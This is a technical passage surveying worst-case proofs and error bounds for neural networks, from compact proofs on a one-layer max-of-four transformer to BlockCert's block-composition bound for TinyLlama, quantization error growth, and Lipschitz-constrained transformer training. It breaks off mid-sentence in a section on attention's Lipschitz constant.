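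Excluding one input in 10,000 from the guarantee therefore increased the radius by at most a fifth, and NeuroDiff's worst-case bounds were already fairly tight here. The increase may be greater for networks whose worst-case bounds are loose.

SimCert's definition covers a single output, but the margin condition extends it to predictions. If each of ten logits stays within 0.12 on 99.99% of a region, all ten stay within it together on at least 99.9%. On those inputs, the two networks predict the same class whenever either network's margin exceeds 0.24, which a top probability of at least 0.56 guarantees. The proof does not identify the exceptions, which can make up as much as 0.1% of the region, so it cannot certify any particular input, and an adversary could search for inputs where the bound fails.

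## A one-layer transformer with low-rank attention weights

Gross and colleagues tested whether knowing how a model works makes worst-case proofs about it shorter. They trained transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Because there are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, they could run a model on all of them and compare each proven bound with its actual performance.

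Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs. It does so by certifying that, apart from floating-point rounding, the network is right on every sequence in particular groups. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes the purpose as measuring how far an explanation compresses a model.

### What the network computes

The model has one attention head, vectors of 32 coordinates, and no MLP, normalization or biases. Let $e_t$ be the learned vector for token $t$, $p_i$ the learned vector for position $i$, and $q$ the last token, where the model gives its answer. The logits are

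$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\,(e_{t_i}+p_i)\,VOU \;+\; (e_q+p_4)\,U ,$$

and the attention weights $\alpha_i$ are the softmax of the scores

$$s_i = \frac{(e_q+p_4)\,QK^\top (e_{t_i}+p_i)^\top}{\sqrt{32}} .$$

The head's weight matrices are $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$, and $U$ turns vectors into logits. The query-key path computes the scores that determine how much the head attends to each token. The output-value path turns the attended tokens into logits. The direct path carries the last token to the logits without passing through the head.

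Each input token is one of 64, so the query-key path is mostly a 64 by 64 table, with a row for each last token and a column for each token the head might attend to. Across 151 trained models, the table's largest singular value averaged about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the table is close to rank one. Its row factor is almost constant, so the scores barely depend on the last token. Its column factor rises with the token's number. An increase of 1 in that number raises the score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies the attention weight by 3.44.

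The head attends exponentially more to larger numbers, and its output-value path mostly copies the number it attends to. Attending to a number raises that number's logit above the others by 21.7 on average. Copying fails only for the smallest six or seven numbers, which are the maximum in about 0.01% of sequences. Token order and the direct path matter little. Deleting the part of the scores that depends on position changes the mean accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

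By the rank-$k$ bound, dropping everything after the first singular value can change the difference between two scores in a row by up to $13\sqrt2 \approx 18$, or 3.3 after the division by $\sqrt{32}$. Two numbers that differ by 2 have scores only about 2.5 apart. The singular values alone therefore don't guarantee that the rank-one surrogate ranks such a pair correctly, even though their ratio is 600 to 1.

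### Brute force and the cubic proof

The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy, takes about $2^{47}$ floating-point operations and uses no knowledge of how the model works.

Shorter proofs use the interpretation and apply pessimal ablation to everything it leaves out. For the position scores, this means assuming that the tokens come in the most harmful order.

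The cubic proof rests on a property of weighted averages. Fix the last number, the largest number and a rival answer, and ignore positions for now. The correct answer's lead over the rival is a weighted average of one contribution per token, plus a constant from the direct path. Multiplying the lead by the softmax denominator, which is positive, turns it into a plain sum with one term $h(t)$ per token. On the sequence 50, 7, 31, 20, the model therefore prefers 50 to the rival if

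$$h(50)+h(7)+h(31)+h(20) > 0 .$$

The sum $h(50)+h(7)+h(31)+h(20)$ is the average of $h(50)+2h(7)+h(20)$ and $h(50)+2h(31)+h(20)$. If the model is right on 50, 7, 7, 20 and on 50, 31, 31, 20, it must also be right on the mixed sequence, which contains both 7 and 31. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this result that includes positions.

A few checks can then certify many sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other three places hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. The proof checks each of the 50 smaller numbers by putting it in both of the smaller numbers' places. If 45 pass, any two of them, repeats included, can fill those places, with the 50 in any of the three places, so 50 checks certify $3 \times 45^2 = 6{,}075$ sequences.

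The number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, because each check involves a largest number, a last number and one other number. This proof certified 95.3% accuracy on average with about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force.

The reduction in computation matters more for longer inputs. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the cubic proof certified 88.4% of the sequences in under two minutes.

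### Sub-cubic proofs

A proof with less than cubic complexity cannot check every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues therefore choose a gap $g$ and group all numbers at least $g$ below the maximum. The proof assumes that each number in the group draws as much attention as any member could and boosts a rival as strongly as any member could, even if different members reach these two extremes. It counts a sequence as a failure if any smaller number in it is less than $g$ below the maximum.

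The attention scores explain why the gap is needed. In the model that the paper examines most closely, the largest number typically led every rival by at least 7 logits, while a smaller number could shift the logits towards a rival by about 43 before attention weighting. A number just below the maximum gets about a third of the maximum's attention weight, so in the worst case it shifts the logits by about 13, which is more than the lead. For a number three below the maximum, the worst-case shift is only 1.1. The gaps were typically between 1 and 5.

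The reported computation covers only checking the proof. Finding the best gaps with the simplest method takes longer than brute force, although Gross and colleagues expect this search to be easy to speed up.

Treating parts separately also loses information when they share a variable. Suppose the correct answer's lead over a rival answer $y$ is the sum of a direct-path term $f(x,y)$ and an attention term $g(y,z)$, where $x$ is the last number and $z$ is the largest. Here is a small invented example.

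| | Rival 1 | Rival 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last number 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Direct path, last number 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Attention, largest number 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Attention, largest number 30 | 14 | 3 |

Each lead is the sum of a direct-path entry and an attention entry from the same column, and the smallest lead is 12. Minimizing the two terms separately gives $0 + 2 = 2$, because their minima are in different columns.

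The mean-plus-difference trick first averages the direct path over last numbers, which gives 0.5 and 11.5. Adding these averages to the attention entries gives a minimum of 12.5. The direct path is at most 1.5 below its column average, so the lead is at least 11. In general,

$$\min_{x,y,z}\bigl(f(x,y)+g(y,z)\bigr) \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\bigl(\bar f(y)+g(y,z)\bigr) + \min_{x,y}\bigl(f(x,y)-\bar f(y)\bigr),$$

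where $\bar f(y)$ is the average over $x$. Neither minimum on the right involves all three variables. The trick works well when $f$ varies mainly with $y$, and it can make the bound worse when $f$ does not. In the trained models, it doubled the certified accuracy of the basic sub-cubic proof, from 0.349 to 0.702, at about the same cost.

### Low-rank surrogates and the row-difference trick

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the query-key and direct-path tables. A cheaper one computes only the leading low-rank part of each table exactly and bounds the rest from its factors. For a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$, the max-row-difference trick uses

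$$\max_{i,j}\bigl((aB)_i-(aB)_j\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k| \max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}) .$$

Only differences between attention scores or between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the attention weights or the prediction. If a row of $B$ is $(100, 101)$, the trick uses the difference between its entries, which is 1, instead of the row's length, which is about 142. A bound based on singular values also has to cover inputs that blend all 64 tokens, although the last token is always just one of them.

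The table gives the averages over all 151 models. "Singular values only" means the proof uses a singular-value bound in place of the tricks.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.999 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank query-key | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank query-key, singular values only | 0.284 | $2^{22}$ |
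| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | 0.0000034 | $2^{21}$ |
| Both low-rank | 0.610 | $2^{21}$ |
| Both low-rank, singular values only | 0.0000034 | $2^{22}$ |

With the tricks, replacing both tables lowers the certified share by only nine percentage points compared with the basic sub-cubic proof. Without the tricks, the certified share for the direct path corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat one number four times, because there are 64 of those, the low-rank error doesn't enter the proof for them, and the model fails to copy the smallest six or seven numbers.

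The low-rank proofs needed no less computation than the basic one at this size. They should need less when the vocabulary is much larger than the width of 32, but even then the saving is limited. None of the proofs has an efficient way to bound the output-value table, so they all multiply it out, which takes computation that grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

Models with a query-key table closer to rank one also had tighter bounds. Among proofs that bound the attention error by its largest singular value, the share of true accuracy recovered rose by about 2 percentage points for each increase of 100 in the ratio of the table's first two singular values. This ratio explained 41% of the variation between models, the clearest trend in any group of proofs. Across different types of proof, however, those that use more of the interpretation tend to give looser bounds, since they also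 discard more of the model.

### How small errors compound

The query-key table is the product of four matrices: the query-side token vectors, $Q$, $K^\top$, and the key-side token vectors. To avoid multiplying them out, Gross and colleagues split each matrix into one or two leading rank-one parts and a remainder. The product then expands into 36 terms, 35 of which are rank one and take little computation to evaluate exactly. The last term is the product of the four remainders, and the proof needs a bound on the largest difference between two entries in the same row of it.

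The table shows this difference and several bounds on it for the same closely examined model. The last column gives each figure divided by 6.9, the average amount the score (before division by $\sqrt{32}$) rises when a number goes up by 1.

| Method | Largest difference | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some factors, then use the row-difference trick | 5.7 | 0.8 |
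| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest singular value of each factor, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row-difference trick applied factor by factor | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each factor, multiplied | 2,732 | 396 |

The true error is too small to make the head attend more to a smaller number than to a larger one. A bound of 14 steps would still allow it to attend more to 36 than to 50, and a bound of 396 steps would allow it to attend more to any number between 0 and 63 than to any other.

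According to the paper, bounding the factors separately gives an error bound orders of magnitude above the true error, and the resulting proof is trivial. This holds for the Frobenius norms, which give a bound about 1,500 times the true error. But applying the row-difference trick factor by factor gives a bound about 52 times the true error, and proofs that use it on the query-key path still certify 31.6% accuracy.

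The bound is loose because it doesn't account for cancellation, as with the interval bounds for the rounded MNIST network. Each multiplication adds up 32 products. If their signs are effectively random, the sum is about 5.7 times a typical product, while the bound assumes 32 times.

Gross and colleagues found little structure in the remainders that could tighten the bound. The remainders' entries looked close to normally distributed. When they replaced the entries with random ones, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, not far below the actual 1.85. The errors in the trained model mostly cancel, as random errors would, but nobody has a short proof that they do. Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise" and speculate that in many networks no short, human-readable reason for the cancellation exists. If so, a better interpretation of the model's algorithm would not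 remove the problem, because the noise remains after the algorithm has been explained.

### Proofs for networks with ReLU layers

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later extended compact proofs to networks with a ReLU layer, using one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. Attention is fixed, so an MLP with 512 units does most of the computation. The units fall into groups, each with its own frequency $k$. Apart from a factor that all units in a group share, unit $i$ computes roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi_i)]$ for inputs $a$ and $b$. Its output contributes to the logit for answer $c$ with a weight of about $\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$.

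Yip and colleagues explain the sum over a group as an approximation to an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\bigr]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each unit contributes one rectangle under the curve, at its phase $\phi_i$. The integral is the surrogate, and its error is the difference between the area under the curve and the total area of the rectangles.

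The proof bounds that error by splitting ReLU into a linear part, which can be handled separately, and an absolute-value part. The curve for the absolute-value part has a slope of at most 2, so within each rectangle it differs from the sampled height by at most twice the distance from $\phi_i$. Summing this over the units and adding a term for output phases that are not exactly $2\phi_i$ gives a bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, without running the model on any of them.

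For the four frequencies in the main model, the bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70 of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, which is lenient because their naive bound is already 0.85, and bounds of this size do not certify any answers. The gap again comes from cancellation, because errors partly offset each other where the rectangles are too dense in one place and too sparse next to it. The paper has no efficient way to calculate by how much.

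Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, certified answers from networks with one hidden ReLU layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 inputs. From a trained network's weights and an interpretation of its units, the proof builds an idealized network that follows the interpretation exactly. The idealized network treats all inputs symmetrically, so running it once gives its margin on every input. The proof then bounds the difference between the two networks' logits on each input, and certifies the trained network's answer wherever the margin is larger than that bound.

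Over 100 trained networks, the average certified accuracy was 50.4%, but few networks were near the average. The proof certified at least 95% for 45 of them and nothing for about half. Inspection showed that another 45 networks did not fit the interpretation, for example because they lacked some of the units it requires. Excluding those 45, the average certified accuracy was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and its speed advantage grows with the number of rearrangements.

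Wu and colleagues also built a proof from an earlier explanation that each unit responds identically to certain groups of rearrangements. The proof certified 0% accuracy for every network, because the possible difference between the idealized and trained networks was larger than the margin. Ablation-style experiments had not exposed the gap in that explanation, and gave similar results even on a network where Wu and colleagues knew the explanation was wrong.

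However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The earlier explanation makes correct observations about individual units, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs to test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, but a score of zero could mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that the proof is clumsy.

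*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) covers a fuller single-layer architecture, with attention, an MLP, layer normalization and position encoding. Its algorithm can sometimes prove that a given string "overwhelms" the model, meaning that the output stays the same whatever text follows, up to a chosen length. When it does, a constant can replace the model on all those continuations without error. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of free tokens, while the number of possible continuations grows exponentially.

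All of these models have one layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to handling larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far written by hand. It argues that crosscoders, which learn a dictionary of features shared across layers, suit compact proofs better than sparse autoencoders, whose features belong to a single layer.

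### Heuristic arguments

Better tools for writing proofs would not remove the compounding noise. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how the unexplained parts typically behave instead of assuming the worst case. They point to work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless there is a known reason not to. Such an argument can be revised when someone finds a new relationship between the parts, whereas a proof has to rule out every harmful relationship in advance.

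In the experiment with random remainders, treating the entries as independent random numbers gives an estimate of 1.31 for the largest row difference. This is far closer to the true 1.85 than the factor-by-factor bound of 97, but it is 29% too low, and the true value is about four standard deviations above the random average. Gross and colleagues noticed that the errors were larger for larger numbers, so the noise had some structure that the presumption of independence leaves out. They suggest that training tolerates more noise for larger numbers because large maxima tend to be further from the next number.

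An estimate that can be too low cannot replace an upper bound in the margin condition, and it is least reliable when someone has chosen the weights or the input to make errors add up. It could still help predict average behaviour. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies this kind of prediction for networks with random weights. It is not yet known whether such methods can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the required error is very small. According to the paper, an estimator for trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably need access to the training run or the selection process, because the final weights alone may not be enough to distinguish structure from noise.

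## Replacing the blocks of TinyLlama

The transformers in the compact proofs had one layer, but language models have dozens of blocks. The obvious way to handle more blocks is to bound the error of each block's surrogate separately and then combine the bounds. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) does this for TinyLlama, a language model with 22 blocks and 1.1 billion parameters. The theorem that combines the bounds is easy to prove, but with the constants available for TinyLlama, the combined bound is vacuous.

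### The composition theorem

Let $B_1, \dots, B_n$ be the network's blocks and $\hat B_1, \dots, \hat B_n$ their surrogates. Both chains start from the same input, $x_0 = \hat x_0$. After $i$ blocks, the network's state is $x_i = B_i(x_{i-1})$ and the surrogate's state is $\hat x_i = \hat B_i(\hat x_{i-1})$. Suppose that $\hat B_i$ and $B_i$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on any single input, and that $\hat B_i$ has Lipschitz constant $L_i$. Then

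$$\lVert \hat x_n - x_n \rVert \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} L_j .$$

In words, the total error is at most the sum of each block's error times the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks.

To prove this, add and subtract $\hat B_i(x_{i-1})$, which is the surrogate block's output on the network's own state. The triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert \hat x_i - x_i \rVert \le \lVert \hat B_i(\hat x_{i-1}) - \hat B_i(x_{i-1}) \rVert + \lVert \hat B_i(x_{i-1}) - B_i(x_{i-1}) \rVert \le L_i \lVert \hat x_{i-1} - x_{i-1} \rVert + \varepsilon_i .$$

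The first term bounds the error from earlier blocks after this block amplifies it, and the second bounds the new error this block adds. Starting from zero error and applying the inequality once per block gives the theorem. For three blocks, the bound is $\varepsilon_3 + L_3\varepsilon_2 + L_3L_2\varepsilon_1$. The first block's constant, $L_1$, does not appear because both chains start from the same input.

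Suppose four blocks all have the same Lipschitz constant and each has an error of at most 0.01. The last column shows the bound for a network as deep as TinyLlama.

| Constant of each block | Bound after 4 blocks | Bound after 22 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 42,000 |
| 10 | 11 | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ |

No better bound follows from these numbers alone. If every block multiplies a number by 2 and its surrogate does the same and then adds 0.01, the errors all have the same sign and the total error equals the bound.

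A Lipschitz constant of 2 is optimistic for a transformer block, because each block adds what it computes to its input. If the added part has Lipschitz constant $K$, the sum can have a constant as large as $1+K$. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) points out that the bound can therefore double at every layer even when $K = 1$. The whole block's constant can be below 1 only if the added part cancels some of the difference between any two inputs.

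The order of the blocks matters when their constants differ. If the four blocks have constants 0.9, 1, 2 and 10 in that order, the bound is 0.51. In the reverse order it is 0.046, because the large constants then come before most of the errors. Using the largest constant for every block gives a bound of 11 in either order. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes both approaches for networks with rounded weights. Gonon and colleagues used one worst-case norm for the whole network in 2023, and Houache and colleagues kept a separate norm for each layer in 2026.

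### Which inputs the local bounds must cover

The proof combines the surrogate's Lipschitz constants with block errors on the original network's states. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) states the theorem for residual networks with the same pairing. The proof can also add and subtract $B_i(\hat x_{i-1})$ instead. It then uses the original blocks' Lipschitz constants, but the block errors must hold on the states that the surrogate's blocks produce. Combining the original blocks' constants with errors measured only on the original network's states does not prove a bound.

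For example, suppose the first block of a network only outputs numbers from 0 to 1, and the second block returns its input unchanged. A surrogate for the second block also returns inputs up to 1 unchanged, but above 1 its output rises 101 times as fast as its input. This surrogate has zero error on every state the network can reach. But if the first block's surrogate outputs 1.05 where the original block outputs 1, the second surrogate turns 1.05 into 6.05, and the final error is 5.05.

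Combining the original block's constant of 1 with the measured error of zero would have predicted a final error of 0.05. Either valid pairing gives the correct value, 5.05. The surrogate's constant of 101 goes with the measured error of zero, which gives $101 \times 0.05 + 0 = 5.05$. The original block's constant of 1 goes with the second surrogate's error of 5 at 1.05, which gives $1 \times 0.05 + 5 = 5.05$.

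A guarantee for every input also requires each $\varepsilon_i$ to cover every state that an allowed input can lead to, and each $L_i$ to hold on a region that contains the states of both chains. If $L_i$ comes from a limit on the block's slope, the region must also contain the straight line between each pair of states. Errors measured on a set of prompts give only a lower bound on $\varepsilon_i$.

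### What BlockCert certified

BlockCert records the vectors entering and leaving each block while a model processes prompts. It runs a surrogate block on the recorded inputs and writes the errors into a file called a certificate. Cryptographic hashes tie the certificate to particular weights, and a separate program can recompute the errors to check that they match. Andric also proved the composition theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

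The surrogate blocks in the experiments have the same architecture and weights as the originals, but a small interpreter runs them in place of the usual software. All of the error comes from numerical differences between the two implementations. The experiments therefore test the measuring and checking procedure, but they do not show that anything simpler can replace a block of TinyLlama.

The table gives the results for the five blocks that Andric reports in detail. Blocks are numbered from 0 to 21. The errors are the lengths of the differences between output vectors, measured on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total.

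| Block | Reported error | Attention constant | MLP constant | Whole-block constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

The paper calls these errors worst-case values over the recorded tokens, but for blocks 5 and 15 they match the mean errors it reports elsewhere. The true maximum for block 15 must be much larger. Its mean error on the ten prompts was 0.024, and 95.5% of tokens were within the tolerance. If the tolerance was 0.01, the paper's example value, the other 4.5% must have averaged an error of at least 0.3.

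The whole-block constants also have gaps. Each is roughly (attention constant + 1) × MLP constant. The verifier auto-LiRPA proved the MLP constants only on a ball of radius 1. TinyLlama's MLPs take normalized vectors with 2,048 coordinates and a length of about 45 before the gain, so a ball of radius 1 covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs, wherever its centre is. Andric calculated the attention constants from the operator norms of the weights, which are not enough on their own because attention's Lipschitz constant also depends on the size of its input.

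The Lean proof shows that the bound holds for any blocks that meet the theorem's conditions, but not that TinyLlama's blocks meet them. Andric acknowledges this and describes the certificates as "data-restricted evidence" that the conditions hold on the recorded prompts.

### Certified growth and measured growth

To see how the bound behaves at this depth, suppose that the constants held everywhere and that each of the 21 blocks after the first had the smallest one in the table, 160,000. The first block's error of 0.002 could then grow to

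$$0.002 \times 160{,}000^{21} \approx 4 \times 10^{106} .$$

This is an illustration, not a certified bound for TinyLlama, because the paper lists constants for only five blocks. Even under the much more favorable assumption that the 17 later blocks without a listed constant all have a constant of 1, the first block's error could grow to $6 \times 10^{18}$, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

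Such bounds are vacuous because TinyLlama normalizes the last block's output before computing logits. Whatever the inputs, two normalized outputs are at most about 91 apart before the gain is applied.

When Andric replaced selected blocks and ran the model, the largest difference at any layer and token was 2.13. Replacing all 22 blocks left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, at 253.1618, a change of 0.00006. An average constant of 1.39 over 21 blocks would be enough to turn an error of 0.002 into 2.13.

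The measurements also don't fit the theorem's most optimistic case, where every Lipschitz constant is at most 1 and the total error therefore can't exceed the sum of the block errors. Even if all 22 block errors were as large as the largest in the table, they would add up to 0.90, less than half of the observed 2.13. So some blocks amplify errors, some block errors are larger than the table suggests, or both.

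A deliberate edit gives a clearer measurement because it changes only one block. Andric multiplied the output of block 15's MLP by 0.33, which made the model refuse 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none. On the test prompts, the edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final hidden state by up to 42.23, about ten times as much.

The later layers are identical in the edited and unedited models, so their combined Lipschitz constant must be at least 9.9. Spread evenly over the six remaining blocks, that is a factor of 1.47 per block. Errors in TinyLlama can therefore grow with depth, though far more slowly than the bounds allow. With a constant of 160,000 per block, the same edit could have changed the final state by $7 \times 10^{31}$.

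Part of the gap between certified and observed error is already present in single operations, before their errors are combined. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies the rounding differences that appear when the same model runs on different graphics processors, with the aim of letting users check whether a cloud provider ran the agreed model. For transformers, the measured differences in a single operation were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the proved worst case.

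Yao and colleagues apply worst-case bounds to a single operation, because multiplying them through the network would give a result too loose to use. If two parties disagree about an output, the protocol repeatedly divides the computation until it finds one disputed operation, then checks only that operation. In tests on Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of attempts to alter the output passed the check against the proved bounds, while none passed a check against measured error levels. But the tighter check has no worst-case guarantee, so an honest result with unusually large rounding differences could fail it.

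### Why errors usually grow slowly

The composition theorem assumes that every error points in the direction that later blocks stretch most. The interval bounds for the rounded MNIST network were loose for a similar reason.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) showed in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* how far this assumption can be from typical behaviour. They added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. The noise vector was 10% as long as the input vector, and the relative error fell rapidly through the later layers.

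Their explanation is that a trained layer stretches the directions that carry the signal more than most other directions. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. A signal along the first direction becomes ten times as long. Random noise spreads over all 100 directions, so its root-mean-square length grows by a factor of only 1.41. Noise that starts at 10% of the signal therefore ends at about 1.4%. But if someone aims the noise along the first direction, it also grows tenfold and stays at 10% of the signal.

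Arora and colleagues used this to improve bounds on how well a network generalizes from its training data. They replaced the product of the layers' operator norms with quantities measured on the training inputs, and left it to future work to show that the same properties hold on the whole domain.

Recent measurements on language models show a second effect, in which blocks partly cancel the errors they inherit. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a model with 64 blocks, to a 4-bit format. Let $\Delta h$ be the error a block inherits and $\Delta u$ the error in the update that the block adds. The squared length of the error after the block is exactly

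$$\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta u \rVert^2 + 2\, \Delta h \cdot \Delta u .$$

If the inherited error has length 3 and the new error has length 1, their sum has length 4 when they point the same way and 3.16 when they are perpendicular. The length stays at 3 if the new error points slightly against the inherited one, with a cosine of −1/6 between them.

In a randomly initialized copy of the model, new errors were almost perpendicular to those inherited from earlier blocks. The total error grew roughly as the number of blocks to the power 0.8, far slower than exponentially. In the trained model, new errors tended to oppose inherited ones, and over the first 48 blocks this halved what they added to the squared length of the total error. The final error was 5.5 times smaller than in the random copy, even though rounding changed both models' weights by almost the same relative amount,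 about 9.5%.

Chen and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the direction of the new errors in blocks 17 to 48 while keeping their length. Removing the part that opposed the inherited error made the final relative error 2.9 times as large. Reversing the errors that had opposed it made the final error 8.4 times as large. Almost all of the cancellation came from how a block responds to an altered input rather than from the change in its own weights. A surrogate with a different structure from the original block might not respond the same way, so these results may not apply to the surrogates used in interpretability.

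The last step, from hidden state to logits, reduced the effect of the error further. Rounding rotated the final vector by an average of 12.5 degrees, but changed its angle to a token's output weights by only 0.16 degrees on average. A rotation in a random direction moves the vector only slightly towards any one token's weights. A rotation directly towards a competing token's weights would affect that token's logit much more. The rounded model's top prediction still differed from the original's at 8% to 13% of positions, although average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

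How much a model damps errors also depends on its size. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, rounded Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to 3 bits and fitted the recurrence

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l ,$$

where $R_l$ is the squared relative error entering block $l$ and $Q_l$ is the block's own contribution. This has the same form as the inequality behind the composition theorem, but the gain $G_l$ is a measured average instead of a worst-case constant. In the middle layers, it stayed above 1 in the smaller models. In the larger ones it was mostly close to 1 or slightly below, apart from isolated peaks. After correcting for guessing, the smallest model kept 31% of its benchmark performance and the largest kept 88%.

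Some architectures accumulate much more error. Looped language models, for example, pass their state through the same blocks several times. With 4-bit weights and activations, *LoopQuant* (2026) reports relative errors above 1.2 over several layers after the first pass, which is worse than the relative error of 1 that would result from replacing the state with zeros.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Chen and colleagues left about 0.28% of token positions out of their main analysis of error growth because the original and rounded models' hidden states had become very different in length there. Across all the models and data sets tested, cancellation removed an average of 50% of new relative error without those positions and 30% with them. Some of these failures changed the model's prediction badly, while others hardly affected it.

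## Transformers trained to have small Lipschitz constants

Ordinary training doesn't constrain Lipschitz constants, and Andric listed constants of 160,000 or more for TinyLlama's blocks. Researchers can instead design and train a transformer so that its certified bound stays small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with up to 145 million parameters. Keeping the bound below 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half, and the model that matched ordinary training has a bound of $10^{264}$.

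### Limiting the weight matrices

The product of the layers' operator norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of a plain ReLU network, so limiting every norm limits the bound. Weight decay, a standard part of training, multiplies each weight matrix by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Whether this guarantees a limit depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Muon, a recent optimizer, makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal, so the update's operator norm is at most $\eta$. If a matrix has norm $w$, its norm after one step is then at most

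$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,w + \eta ,$$

which equals $w$ when $w = 1/\lambda$. A matrix that starts below $1/\lambda$ therefore stays below it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 10. AdamW, an older and very common optimizer, does not control the operator norm of its updates, so the argument fails there.

Spectral normalization enforces a limit by dividing the matrix by its largest singular value, but this shrinks all the other singular values too. Newhouse and colleagues designed a more selective method for Muon, called spectral soft cap. The matrix $WW^\top W$ has the same singular directions as $W$, and its singular values are the cubes of those of $W$. Adding or subtracting a multiple of it therefore changes each singular value of $W$ separately, and no singular value decomposition is needed. The method replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$, then repeats the step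 on the result with a plus sign. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37 and a value of 1 falls to 0.97, while a value of 0.1 hardly changes. The training code sets $\alpha$ at each step so that the shrinkage offsets the largest growth one Muon update could cause.

In about 2,400 training runs of small image classifiers and small transformers, networks trained with weight decay or spectral normalization reached the same loss with a lower Lipschitz bound under Muon than under AdamW.

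### Why attention needs bounded inputs

Limiting a transformer's weights is not enough to guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that ordinary dot-product attention with nonzero weights, however small, has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

The proof is easiest to follow when each of the $N$ tokens is a single number. Token $i$ gives token $j$ the score $a x_i x_j$, and its output is the average of all the tokens, weighted by the softmax of these scores. At $x_i = 0$ every score is zero, so all tokens get equal weight. The derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$ is then

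$$a \,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac1N ,$$

and the variance can be as large as we like. For example, take $a = 1$ and the tokens 0, 100 and −100. The first token's output is 0. If that token changes from 0 to 0.1, its scores for the other two become 10 and −10, almost all the attention goes to the token at 100, and the output jumps to nearly 100.

A bounded domain restores a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give an explicit bound for one attention head when every token vector has length at most $R$. For a text of $n$ tokens in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones, as in GPT models, the constant is at most

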